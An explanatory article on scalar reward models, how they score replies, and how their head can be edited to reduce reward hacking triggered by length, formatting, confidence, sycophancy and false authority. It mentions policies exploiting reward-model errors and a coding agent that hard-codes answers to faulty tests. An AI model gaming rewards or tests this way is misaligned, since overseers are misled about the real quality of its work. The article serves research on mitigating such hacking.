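# How scalar reward models turn hidden states into scores, and how their sensitivity to reward hacking can be edited

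## What is a scalar reward model, and what does it mean to hack one?

A reward model is a neural network that gives a number to a reply written for a prompt. Its developers intend the number to represent how much people would like the reply. Nobody can write down a formula for a good reply, but people can say which of two replies is better, and a reward model learns from many thousands of these choices. It can then score replies that no person has seen. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as to recent machine learning.

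Some tasks do not need a reward model, because a program can compare a maths answer with the known solution or run code against tests. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that such simple rules often cannot capture complex human preferences, so reward models are still needed.

A scalar reward model is a language model in which developers have replaced the output layer, which normally predicts the next word, with a layer that gives a single number. This design is simpler than some other reward models, such as chat models that write out a verdict, or ArmoRM, which scores a reply on 19 separate objectives and then combines the scores.

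### From text to score

A reward model takes a prompt and a reply together as one text. For example, the prompt might be "Why do leaves change color in autumn?", and a short reply might explain that the green pigment fades and other pigments show through. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, an open reward model that Nadaf (2026) examines in *reward-lens*, each vector has 4,096 numbers.

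The vectors then pass through 32 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token's vector on its own. Each part computes a new vector and adds it to a running total called the residual stream. After the last layer, the vector at any position is the token's starting vector plus 64 additions, two from each layer.

The score depends on the last token's vector alone. Attention in these networks only looks backwards, so the last position is the one place that can draw on the whole prompt and the whole reply. A final normalisation step rescales the vector there, and the result is the final hidden state, h. The reward head is another vector of the same length, w, whose numbers the model learned in training. The score is

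r = w · h + b

where the dot means: multiply each number in h by the matching number in w, and add up the products. The constant b is a single number. Everything before the head is the backbone. So whatever the network has worked out about the reply can affect the score only through the 4,096 numbers in h, and the same w weighs those numbers for every prompt.

### Training on comparisons

The training data are pairs of replies to one prompt, with a label saying which reply the judge chose. To turn scores into a prediction about the label, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

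P(reply 1 beats reply 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. The training loss for a pair is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is small when the chosen reply scores well above the rejected one (0.13 for a lead of two points) and large when it scores well below (2.13 for a deficit of two).

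Only the difference between the scores enters the formula. The constant b is in both scores, so it cancels:

(w · h₁ + b) − (w · h₂ + b) = w · (h₁ − h₂)

Anything else that depends on the prompt alone cancels too. A score of 4.5 therefore means nothing by itself, and nothing in the training makes scores comparable across prompts. For developers who want scores that average zero, Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, the guide to a library for training such models, describes an optional loss that penalises the squared sum of the two scores in a pair. This loss is off by default.

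The same algebra shows how a bad habit gets into the head. On one pair, a training step changes w by an amount proportional to

(1 − σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)) × (h_chosen − h_rejected)

So w moves towards whatever separates the chosen hidden state from the rejected one, and it moves furthest on pairs that the model currently gets wrong. (The backbone changes at the same time, so h changes too.) Suppose that judges usually chose the longer reply because it was usually more thorough. Then length is part of the difference, and w picks it up along with thoroughness. The loss does not distinguish the reason for a choice from something that merely came with it. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) attribute this problem to the tendency of deep networks to learn shortcuts, together with noisy and subjective labels.

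### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection, in which developers sample N replies from a language model and keep the one with the highest score. The language model that developers filter or train with these scores is called the policy.

Developers also use reward models to label data. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) used reward models to score five replies to each of about 60,000 prompts, then labelled the highest-scoring reply as preferred and the lowest-scoring as dispreferred. They trained policies on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reward model once the pairs are labelled.

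In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the policy's replies throughout training, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The size of the differences between scores affects training, as well as their order, whereas best-of-N uses only the order.

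### Two things called reward hacking

Researchers use the phrase "reward hacking" for two different events, and papers do not always say which they mean.

In one sense of the term, used by Duan and colleagues, reward hacking occurs when a policy exploits false correlations in the reward model and so earns high scores for behaviour that people did not want. A policy can also hack its reward without any reward model, for instance when a coding agent hard-codes the answers to faulty tests. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) address that case by steering the policy's own hidden states rather than repairing the score.

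The other is an error in the reward model itself: it gives a flawed reply a higher score than a sound one. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, use the phrase in this way, and call the sound reply "gold" and the flawed one "hacked". No policy and no training run need be involved. Two texts and their scores are enough. (To say that a reward model "prefers" a reply means only that the reply gets the higher score.)

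The methods described below deal with the reward model's errors, because a policy trained on the scores can exploit only the errors they contain. Correcting an error may not reduce hacking, though, because an error does harm in training only if the policy comes to produce the kind of text on which it occurs. A reward model could also improve on a fixed set of test pairs and still have other errors that a policy would exploit.

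Some evidence suggests that a reward model's biases can pass to the policy. When Shinoda and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on labels from the open reward model FsfairX, the trained model's replies on the AlpacaEval test became about a fifth longer on average. Its length-corrected win rate also rose, from 26% to 38%, so the added length was not all padding.

### What sets the errors off

Length is the most familiar trigger for reward hacking. Formatting is another, including bold text, extra paragraphs and exclamation marks. A confident tone can raise a score, and so can agreement with the user (sycophancy). For legal and policy questions, Liu and colleagues also list false authority, such as unsupported appeals to sources, and the removal of necessary caveats.

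For the leaf question, Shinoda and colleagues compared the short, correct reply with a longer one that opens with "Sure!", uses bold type, and falsely says that trees release a special "autumn hormone" which turns the leaves red. FsfairX scored the false reply slightly higher, at −3.0312, than the correct one, at −3.0468.

That is a gap of 0.0156, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a 50.4% chance that people would prefer the false reply. The gap also equals the distance between neighbouring numbers of this size in bfloat16, a compact number format researchers often use to run these models, so the two scores may be as close as the format allows without a tie. The pair is therefore weak evidence of a strong bias. But best-of-N selection picks the reply with the higher score, however small the lead, so it would return the invented hormone.

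The triggers also don't work in the same direction in every model. In Nadaf's probes, the Skywork model scored confident and heavily formatted variants lower, while ArmoRM scored them higher. Both scored sycophantic variants lower. Each probe used only two pairs, so the safe conclusion is that anyone who wants to correct a bias should first check whether the model has it and in which direction.

### What the benchmarks measure

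Two benchmarks come up again and again in this research. Both count how often a reward model puts the right reply on top.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests a reward model's general ability with 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction-following, maths, safety, focus (staying on the topic) and ties. In the first five, each prompt comes with one right reply and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. The ties domain has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. For these, a good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without large gaps among the right ones.

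RewardBench 2 also compares its scores with performance in downstream use. Across 113 reward models, the average score had a correlation of 0.87 with results from best-of-16 selection on other tasks. It predicted PPO results much less well. Reward models with scores anywhere from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good policies, and some high scorers did badly when they came from a different base model than the policy. A good RewardBench 2 score after an edit is therefore fair evidence that the reward model has kept its general ability, but it predicts reinforcement learning results poorly.

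*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) opens with an example closer to hacking, in which a reward model scores three replies to a question about Schrödinger's cat. The correct reply, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. The same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" is wrong, but it scored only 0.01 lower, at 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

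The benchmark does this systematically for chat, code, maths and safety. For most of it, the same language model, GPT-4o, wrote both the right and the wrong replies, so that a reward model cannot do well by recognising the style of a stronger writer. Each reply then exists in three versions: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting (headings, bold text, lists). In chat, the correct replies average 40, 351 and 423 tokens. Pairing every right version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt, which fall into three splits:

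| Split | Comparison | A scorer that only rewards elaborate style |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | The right reply has the more elaborate style | 100% |
| Normal | Both replies have the same style | about 50% |
| Hard | The wrong reply has the more elaborate style | 0% |

The last column is calculated rather than measured, but it shows why people watch the hard split. The facts in the replies are the same in every split, and only the pairing of styles changes. On the hard split, style always favors the wrong reply, so accuracy below 50% means that style outweighs correctness more often than not. The reward model with the best overall average in 2024, an earlier Skywork model, scored 46.6% on this split.

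The hard split can mislead on its own, because a scorer that always favoured the plainer reply would get 100%. Something close to this happened when Shinoda and colleagues tried an existing correction that estimates how much of each score comes from length and subtracts it. The correction mostly replaced FsfairX's bias with the opposite one, raising its accuracy from 50% to 80% on the hard split and lowering it from 88% to 60% on the easy one, while its overall accuracy stayed at 71%.

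The 2024 figures are also out of date. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues report 86.5% on the hard split for a model with eight billion parameters, and 93.5% for an experimental version. They kept the Bradley-Terry loss but trained on 26 million preference pairs curated by people and language models. So style does not have to dominate a scalar score. However, the smallest model in the series still reached only 54.8%, and it also did badly on false authority in RewardHackBench, a newer set of matched gold and hacked replies. Better data can help a lot, but not everyone can collect 26 million curated pairs for each new fault, which is a reason to try editing a finished model.

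### Directions in the hidden space

Editing a reward model requires some geometry. A vector can be pictured as an arrow, and a direction is a vector scaled to length one. The dot product of two vectors is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The projection of a vector onto a direction is the part of the vector that lies along that direction. For example, the projection of (3, 4) onto the horizontal axis is (3, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 4). A subspace is everything that can be reached by adding multiples of a few given vectors, just as two arrows on a table top that aren't parallel can reach every point of the table. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two directions picked at random are usually nearly at right angles, with a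 cosine typically about 0.016 above or below zero.

Editing out a bias also assumes that the linear representation hypothesis holds for it. The hypothesis says that many concepts correspond to directions in the hidden space, so that moving a hidden state along the direction for, say, formality gives the state of a more formal text. The usual way to look for such a direction is to subtract the average hidden state of informal replies from that of formal replies and scale the result to length one, which gives the difference-of-means direction. If the hypothesis holds for a bias, researchers can find its direction, compare it with w, and remove it. If the network instead spreads the bias over many directions, or uses different ones in different contexts, removing one will leave some of the bias behind and may damage something else.

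Nadaf looked for six such directions in the Skywork model: agreement, verbosity, helpfulness, formality, confidence and hedging. Their cosines with w ranged from 0.245 to 0.340, far above chance. Adding more of a direction to the residual stream raised the score linearly, by about one point per unit for agreement. Nadaf takes this as a strong sign that the model represents the concept linearly.

The numbers support a weaker claim than that. Dividing each concept's slope by its cosine gives nearly the same figure for all six, between 2.8 and 2.95. A linear head would produce that pattern for any direction added shortly before it, even a meaningless one. Oddly, confidence and hedging also raise the score by similar amounts, though they are close to opposites, so the six directions may well share some component that has little to do with their names. In ArmoRM the largest cosine was only 0.080.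 A harder test of the hypothesis is to remove a direction and check whether the bias disappears on replies that weren't used to find that direction.

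## What does a linear head imply about what the score responds to?

The backbone of a reward model is too complicated to work through by hand, but the last step is a single weighted sum of the final hidden state, with weights w. Given w, we can calculate by hand how a change in that hidden state would change the score. This also means that two kinds of edit that look different, one to the hidden state and one to the head, are equivalent.

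### Sensitivity to a direction

Take two replies to one prompt whose hidden states differ by t units along a direction v and in no other way. The gap between their scores is

w · (h₁ − h₂) = t (w · v)

so w · v is the number of points that one unit along v is worth. This number is the score's sensitivity to v. It equals the length of w times the cosine of the angle between w and v.

When v is at right angles to w, the sensitivity is zero, so moving a hidden state along v doesn't change the score. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the directions at right angles to w form a subspace of 4,095 dimensions, so two replies can have very different hidden states and exactly the same score. Finding a feature in the hidden state therefore doesn't show that it affects the score. Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some attribute of the text from h. If flattery moved hidden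 states only at right angles to w, a probe could detect it perfectly even though it had no effect on the score.

### Editing the hidden state or editing the head

There are two obvious ways to stop a direction v from affecting the score. One is to subtract from each hidden state its component along v, which gives h′ = h − (v · h)v. The score, leaving out the constant b, is then

w · h′ = w · h − (v · h)(w · v)

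The other is to leave the hidden states alone and subtract the component along v from the head, which gives w′ = w − (w · v)v. Now the score is

w′ · h = w · h − (w · v)(v · h)

The right-hand sides are equal, so each reply gets the same score under either edit, including replies nobody considered when choosing v. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) used the same identity for a classifier of biographies. They folded the projection into the classifier's weights to see which words had lost influence.

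Developers can remove several directions the same way, with one subtraction for each, if the directions are all perpendicular to one another. When directions overlap, separate subtractions remove the shared part twice, so developers first find perpendicular directions that span the same subspace.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) subtracts directions from the hidden state just before the head, while HARVE (Liu and colleagues) subtracts them from the head. With a linear head, the two edits give identical scores if they use the same directions and strength. So any difference in performance must come from the choice of directions and strength, or from the models and tests used. Editing the head is more convenient because the developer changes one vector once and then runs the model as usual.

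The equivalence holds only for edits to the final hidden state. If a developer subtracts v after layer 20 of a 32-layer network, twelve more layers of non-linear processing follow, and in general no change to w has the same effect. The equivalence also requires a fixed w. In ArmoRM, a gating network weights each objective according to the prompt, so, as Nadaf notes, there is no single reward direction in the simple sense. The same edit to ArmoRM's hidden states would amount to a different head edit for each prompt.

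### The strength of an edit

Developers can also subtract more or less than the whole component:

w′ = w − α(w · v)v

Because v has length one, v · v = 1, and the new sensitivity to v is

w′ · v = (1 − α)(w · v)

An edit strength of 0.5 halves the sensitivity, and a strength of 1 removes it. Above 1, the sensitivity changes sign. At 1.25, a change that used to raise the score by one point lowers it by a quarter of a point, and at 2 it lowers it by a full point.

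For any other direction u, the sensitivity changes by −α(w · v)(v · u), which is zero when u is at right angles to v. If u is a direction for accuracy and overlaps with v, removing a rewarded v also removes some of the reward for accuracy.

The edits can be fairly small. Nadaf found that the concept most closely aligned with the Skywork model's w had a cosine of 0.340 with it. Removing even that concept's direction entirely would turn w by about 20 degrees and shorten it by 6%. Shortening w without turning it shrinks all score gaps in proportion, which can matter in reinforcement learning but not in best-of-N selection.

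### A worked example

Suppose the hidden space has only two dimensions, correctness and polish, and w = (1, 0.8). The gold response has h = (2, 1) and scores 2 + 0.8 = 2.8. The hacked response is less correct but more polished, with h = (1, 3). It scores 1 + 2.4 = 3.4, which is higher than the gold response's score, so this is a fooled pair.

The shift from gold to hacked is (1, 3) − (2, 1) = (−1, 2). Its dot product with w is 0.6, and its squared length is 5, so the component of w along it is (0.6 / 5) × (−1, 2) = (−0.12, 0.24). Subtracting that from w gives (1.12, 0.56). Both responses now score 2.8. At a strength of 1.25 the head becomes (1.15, 0.5), and the gold response wins by 2.8 to 2.65. (The gold score stays at 2.8 only because these particular numbers put the gold response at right angles to the shift.)

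A developer who knew which axis was polish could instead delete that axis, leaving w = (1, 0). The table adds two replies: a bolder hack with more polish and a better-presented version of the gold response.

| Head | w | Gold (2, 1) | Hacked (1, 3) | Bolder hack (1, 4) | Polished gold (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | (1, 0.8) | 2.80 | 3.40 | 4.20 | 4.40 |
| Shift removed, α = 1 | (1.12, 0.56) | 2.80 | 2.80 | 3.36 | 3.92 |
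| Shift removed, α = 1.25 | (1.15, 0.50) | 2.80 | 2.65 | 3.15 | 3.80 |
| Polish axis deleted | (1, 0) | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Removing the shift increases the weight of correctness relative to polish. One unit of correctness now raises the score as much as 2 units of polish, up from 1.25 before the edit. The hacked response has one unit less correctness and two units more polish than the gold response, so the two now tie. The bolder hack has three units more polish for the same loss of correctness, so it still beats the gold response. Raising the edit strength to 1.67 makes them tie.

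Deleting the polish axis stops both hacks, but it also makes the polished gold response score the same as the plain one, which is a loss if clear presentation is worth rewarding. The shift edit keeps some reward for polish and raises the weight on correctness from 1 to 1.12, because the hacked response was the less correct of the two.

A tie is also not quite enough. HARVE's benchmark counts ties as failures, so an edit of exactly 1 would not rescue this pair.

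The axes of a real hidden space aren't labelled, so in practice choosing between these two edits means choosing which responses to compare. Fein and colleagues estimate a length direction from concise and wordy versions of the same correct maths answer. This holds correctness fixed, so it comes closer to finding the polish axis. Comparing gold with hacked responses finds the shift, which includes the loss of correctness.

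### Averages and covariance

The same reasoning works for a whole dataset. Covariance measures how two quantities vary together: it is the average product of their deviations from their means. If a is some attribute of a reply, such as its length, then

Cov(r, a) = Cov(w · h + b, a) = w · Cov(h, a)

where Cov(h, a) is a vector that holds the covariance of a with each coordinate of h. So one vector and w together settle how the score covaries with length. If an edit puts w at right angles to that vector, the covariance is zero.

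For a yes-or-no attribute, this vector points in a familiar direction. Let a be 1 for long replies and 0 for short ones, let p be the share of long replies, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average hidden states of the two groups. The overall average is pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀, so

Cov(h, a) = pμ₁ − p(pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

For a yes-or-no attribute, the covariance vector is the difference of means multiplied by the share of replies with the attribute and the share without it. If half of the replies are long and they score 1.2 points higher on average, the covariance between length and score is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.3. Removing the difference-of-means direction at strength 1 brings this covariance to zero and makes the two average scores equal. For an attribute with many values, such as a word count or an activation, removing the covariance vector also brings the covariance to zero. *BIASREDUCER*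 (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits the head along vectors of this kind.

The guarantee is exact, but it covers only averages over the data the developer used to estimate the direction. Long replies might still score too high on legal questions and too low on recipes, if the errors cancel on average.

It also matters whether the data mix replies to different prompts. Coding questions might get both longer replies and higher scores, so length and score would covary positively even if length had no effect between two replies to the same question. Taking differences between replies to the same prompt avoids this. Fein and colleagues make a related criticism of existing length penalties, which developers usually tune on statistics pooled over many prompts. A penalty that works on the pooled data may not work in best-of-N selection, where all the candidates answer the same prompt.

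### Erasing a concept from a representation

These identities are older than reward-model editing. Much of the theory comes from work on fairness, where researchers wanted to stop classifiers from using attributes such as gender. Ravfogel and colleagues proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute from a representation, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats these steps on what is left until no linear classifier can do better than guessing.

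A linear classifier told word vectors that leaned towards "male" from those that leaned towards "female" with 100% accuracy before the procedure and 49.3% after 35 rounds. A neural network with one small hidden layer still reached 85%, so the vectors still contained the information in a non-linear form. Removing ten directions chosen by hand, from pairs such as "he" and "she", left linear accuracy at 80.7%, while removing ten learned directions lowered it to 54.4%.

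The 85% would be alarming in a fairness or privacy setting, where someone might train a stronger classifier on the released vectors. It matters much less at the last step of a reward model, where only the linear head w turns h into a score. If the group means of h are equal, the average scores are equal too, even if h still contains a non-linear trace of gender or length.

INLP can remove many directions, though. For biographies represented with the language model BERT, Ravfogel and colleagues trained 300 classifiers in turn. The gap between men and women in how often a profession classifier got their profession right fell from 0.184 to 0.095, and the classifier's overall accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this kind of removal can fail when the output layer is linear and fixed,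 as in a reward model. A probe uses any feature that helps it predict the attribute, including features that belong to the main task.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) showed that a single projection, removing only the difference-of-means direction, hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. The projection also disturbed the rest of the space less, as measured by which words stayed close to each other, but INLP did better on one test of word associations.

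Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear predictors of an attribute can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the groups defined by that attribute all have the same average representation. Equal averages are sufficient because, with a convex loss (one that curves upwards, like the usual training losses), a linear predictor's average loss on a group is at least its loss at the group's mean. If all the groups have the same mean, the predictor can therefore do no better than giving the same answer for every example. For a yes-or-no attribute, one projection is enough, because removing the direction of the difference between the two group means makes them equal.

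Many edits satisfy this condition. Write c for the difference of means. All that a head needs is w′ · c = 0, which is one equation for 4,096 unknown weights. The edit described so far satisfies it by subtracting a multiple of c. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) takes account of the fact that hidden states vary more in some directions than in others. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, applying LEACE before a linear head amounts to

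w′ = w − [(w · c) / (c · Σ⁻¹c)] Σ⁻¹c

plus a change in the constant, which cancels whenever two replies are compared. The plain edit makes the smallest possible change to w. LEACE makes the smallest possible change to the scores, in mean square. (This follows from a theorem of Belrose and colleagues which holds for a wide family of ways to measure the size of a change, including one that counts only the change in score.)

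So LEACE should have fewer unintended effects. But it requires estimating Σ, which has about 8.4 million distinct entries for a model with 4,096 dimensions, too many to estimate well from a few hundred examples. HARVE, Fein's method and BIASREDUCER all use plain subtraction instead, even though LEACE inspired BIASREDUCER.

Belrose and colleagues also ran the biography test. LEACE lowered the gap between men and women from 0.198 to 0.084, and accuracy on professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the profession classifier on the erased vectors raised accuracy slightly, to 78.1%, but also raised the gap to 0.158. Averages for men and women can be equal over the whole dataset and still differ within each profession, and a refitted classifier can use those differences. Editing a reward model and then training it further carries a similar risk. The problem is worse after a head edit, because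 the hidden states are unchanged and ordinary training could restore the old weights.

### When the attribute goes together with quality

Equal averages are a sensible target if an attribute is unrelated to quality. But length is often related to quality, since a thorough answer needs a certain number of words. Removing all covariance with length then does harm, and how much is easy to calculate.

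Suppose that half of the replies are sound and half are flawed, and that 70% of the sound replies are long but only 30% of the flawed ones are. An ideal reward model would give every sound reply 1 and every flawed reply 0, whatever its length. Long replies would then average 0.7 and short ones 0.3, so the score would correlate with length even though the model has no length bias. If an edit makes the two averages equal but keeps the gap of 1 between sound and flawed replies of the same length, it creates a bias against length, scoring every long reply 0.4 lower than a short reply of the same quality.

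He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove the general result. In terms of the example, if soundness and length are associated, no linear score can meet all three of these conditions at once:

- long and short replies have the same average score overall
- long and short replies of the same quality have the same average score
- sound and flawed replies have different average scores

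If the gap d between sound and flawed replies is the same in both length groups, the forced penalty is βd, where β is the share of long replies that are sound minus the share of short replies that are sound (0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 in the example). The penalty therefore grows as the association between length and soundness gets stronger.

This could explain some of the over-correction people see in practice, such as the length correction that reversed FsfairX's bias in the test by Shinoda and colleagues. Removing the deserved part of the length effect along with the undeserved part would probably cause a reversal, but so would a correction that was too strong.

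He and colleagues address this with TC-LEACE, which computes the difference between the attribute groups separately within each task label and removes only those differences. For a reward model, this would mean comparing long sound replies with short sound replies, and long flawed replies with short flawed ones. Ravfogel and colleagues did something similar in 2020 by training each of their gender classifiers on people from a single profession. The matched maths answers that Fein and colleagues used are another way to make such comparisons.

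The experiments behind TC-LEACE used images, so they support the mechanism but don't measure how large the effect is in reward models. In 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, 88% of the images with a chest tube also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the rest. He and colleagues wanted vectors that were useful for diagnosing a collapsed lung but did not reveal the tube. After ordinary LEACE, a linear classifier was worse at diagnosing collapsed lungs, and other classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. TC-LEACE recovered most of the lost diagnostic performance, and tubes were not much easier to detect than after LEACE.

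Another approach is to protect quality explicitly. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) introduces SPLINCE, which removes the representation's covariance with the attribute while keeping its covariance with the task label. The paper shows that this protection can matter only if developers keep the old output layer or refit it with a penalty on large weights. An edited reward model keeps its old weights apart from the edit, so SPLINCE could help there. But it can't avoid the three-way conflict because, as He and colleagues show, it must leave some linear trace of the attribute among examples with the same task label whenever attribute and task are associated.

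Estimating from small samples adds error to all of these methods. For strong attributes, and with data rescaled to vary equally in all directions, He and colleagues find that the squared difference left on new data grows with the number of dimensions and shrinks with the number of examples. Reward models have thousands of dimensions, and the sets of matched replies are often small.

### Retraining the last layer

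Editing w can help only if the backbone has already learned what makes a reply good. Research on image classifiers gives some reason for optimism. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied a network trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds on images where the background matched the bird 95% of the time. Its accuracy was only 73.8% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. When tested on the same birds against plain grey backgrounds, the network reached 93.7% on its worst group, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds, so it had learned to recognise the birds but was giving the background too much weight.

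To fix this, they replaced the last layer with a new one trained on a small dataset in which all the combinations were equally common, and left the rest of the network unchanged. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on the standard bird benchmark, and from 46.9% to 88.3% on a hair-colour task where blond men made up 1% of the data. Average accuracy fell by about four points on both. The gains were smaller on two text tasks, which are closer to what a reward model does. Worst-group accuracy rose from 65.9% to 74.7% in judging whether one sentence contradicts another, and from 55.6% to 70.1% in spotting toxic comments.

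A hacked response that is polished and wrong closely parallels a waterbird on land, because both break a correlation that held in most of the training data. Retraining the head on such cases changes all of its weights, while a projection changes w only along the chosen directions. The projection is therefore more limited, but also less likely to fit noise when there are few examples.

Kirichenko and colleagues cite a follow-up by Qiu and colleagues (2023), who avoided the need for a balanced dataset by giving more weight to held-out examples on which the network had a high loss. They also cite Lee and colleagues (2022), who found that the right layer to retrain depends on how the data has changed, so it isn't always the last one. According to *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), last-layer retraining depends on the network having learned both the useful and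 the misleading features, but relying too much on the misleading ones in its last layer.

That condition can fail. When Kirichenko and colleagues built images in which an easy cue predicted the label perfectly and the real object was hard to recognise, the network did not learn the object's features well enough for a new last layer to use them. They also tried to make an image classifier rely more on shape and less on texture. Retraining the last layer raised the share of decisions that followed shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training a whole network on images without the usual textures gave 81.4%. Similarly, if a backbone's hidden states don't distinguish real court cases from invented ones, no choice of w will make the score depend on the difference.

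### What happens before the head

Everything above concerns h, the state after the final normalisation. The score is not linear in the residual stream x before that step. In a typical Llama-style model, the normalisation divides x by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned number. The learned numbers can be folded into w because they are the same for every reply, but the division can't be, because the size of x varies between replies. Nadaf's library therefore leaves the normalisation in place when it runs the model.

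Because the hidden state x is divided by its root-mean-square size, even a direction with no weight can change the score. Suppose two coordinates have combined weights (1, 0). For x = (3, 0), the root-mean-square size is 2.12 and the score is 3 / 2.12 = 1.41. For x = (3, 4), the size is 3.54 and the score drops to 0.85. Doubling x doesn't change the score, because the size doubles too.

Removing a direction before the normalisation therefore differs from removing it afterwards. The earlier edit also makes x smaller, so the division scales up what is left, and it does so most for the replies that had the most of that direction. This could reverse the order of two replies with close scores. Developers who want the exact equivalence between the two edits have to take their hidden states from after the normalisation.

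The head's linearity also doesn't reveal where in the network a feature comes from. If w · v is large, v matters at the last step, but any of the 64 additions to the residual stream could have put it there. Multiplying each addition by w gives contributions that sum to the score, once the normalisation is accounted for. But later layers respond to what earlier layers have written, so, as Nadaf stresses, a component's contribution can differ from the change in score that altering it would cause.

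## Where in the network does the preference form?

An edit to w changes only the last step, after 32 layers have shaped the hidden state. If researchers knew which layers produce a bias, they could better choose where to intervene. In ordinary language models, researchers often convert each layer's state into a prediction of the next word. A reward model has no next-word output, so Nadaf built the reward-lens library around the dot product with w instead. The library tracks the score through the layers, divides it among the parts of the network, and swaps the outputs of those parts between two responses to measure how the score changes.

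Nadaf tried these tools on the Skywork model and ArmoRM, which both have 32 layers. The test pairs came from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, and each has a preferred and a rejected response. Each model processed about 695 pairs: 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity.

### Following the gap through the layers

The first tool computes the dot product of w with the last token's residual stream after each layer, as if that layer were the last one. Subtracting one response's score from the other's gives a score gap at every layer. Nadaf then records the depth at which the gap first reaches half its final size. If the final gap is 6 points and the gap first reaches 3 points at layer 29 of 32, the depth is 29/32, or about 0.91.

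The table gives the average depth, with its standard deviation across pairs, and the average size of the final gap.

| Kind of pair | Skywork depth | Skywork gap | ArmoRM depth | ArmoRM gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 6.4 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 9.4 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 5.2 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |

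In the Skywork model, the gap typically reaches half its final size at about layer 29, whatever the kind of pair. This is the library's best-supported result, since it rests on hundreds of pairs and varies little between them. The tool leaves out the final normalisation at the intermediate layers, but Nadaf reports that including it hardly changes the depths.

However, this result shows only where a difference between two responses becomes visible along w, which may be many layers after the network has detected it. Suppose that layer 10 detects a factual error and records it in a direction at right angles to w, and that layer 30 uses this record to lower the score. The gap along w would stay at zero until layer 30. Training does not directly push the earlier hidden states to line up with w, because w multiplies only the final state.

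### ArmoRM's 19 objectives

Nadaf suggests that ArmoRM's earlier and more variable depths reflect its design. To judge that, we need to know how ArmoRM computes a score.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built their multi-objective reward model from a finished scalar one in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. According to their model card, the scalar model was FsfairX, which scored the answer with the invented autumn hormone slightly above the correct one. They froze its backbone and used linear regression to fit 19 new weight vectors, each predicting one kind of rating. Five of the ratings come from the HelpSteer dataset (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity), five come from UltraFeedback (including truthfulness and honesty), and five concern code. Of the other four, one is a safe-or-unsafe label and three are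 general quality judgements.

Most of these objectives correlate strongly with verbosity. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple λ of the verbosity score from each one, with λ chosen so that the correlation disappears on a reference dataset. A small gating network then takes the hidden state at the end of the prompt and produces 19 non-negative weights g that add up to one. The score is the sum of the corrected objectives, weighted by g.

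Each objective is linear in h, so for any one prompt the whole calculation collapses into a single reward head:

w_prompt = Σ gᵢ (wᵢ − λᵢ w_verbosity)

ArmoRM is thus a scalar reward model whose head changes from prompt to prompt.

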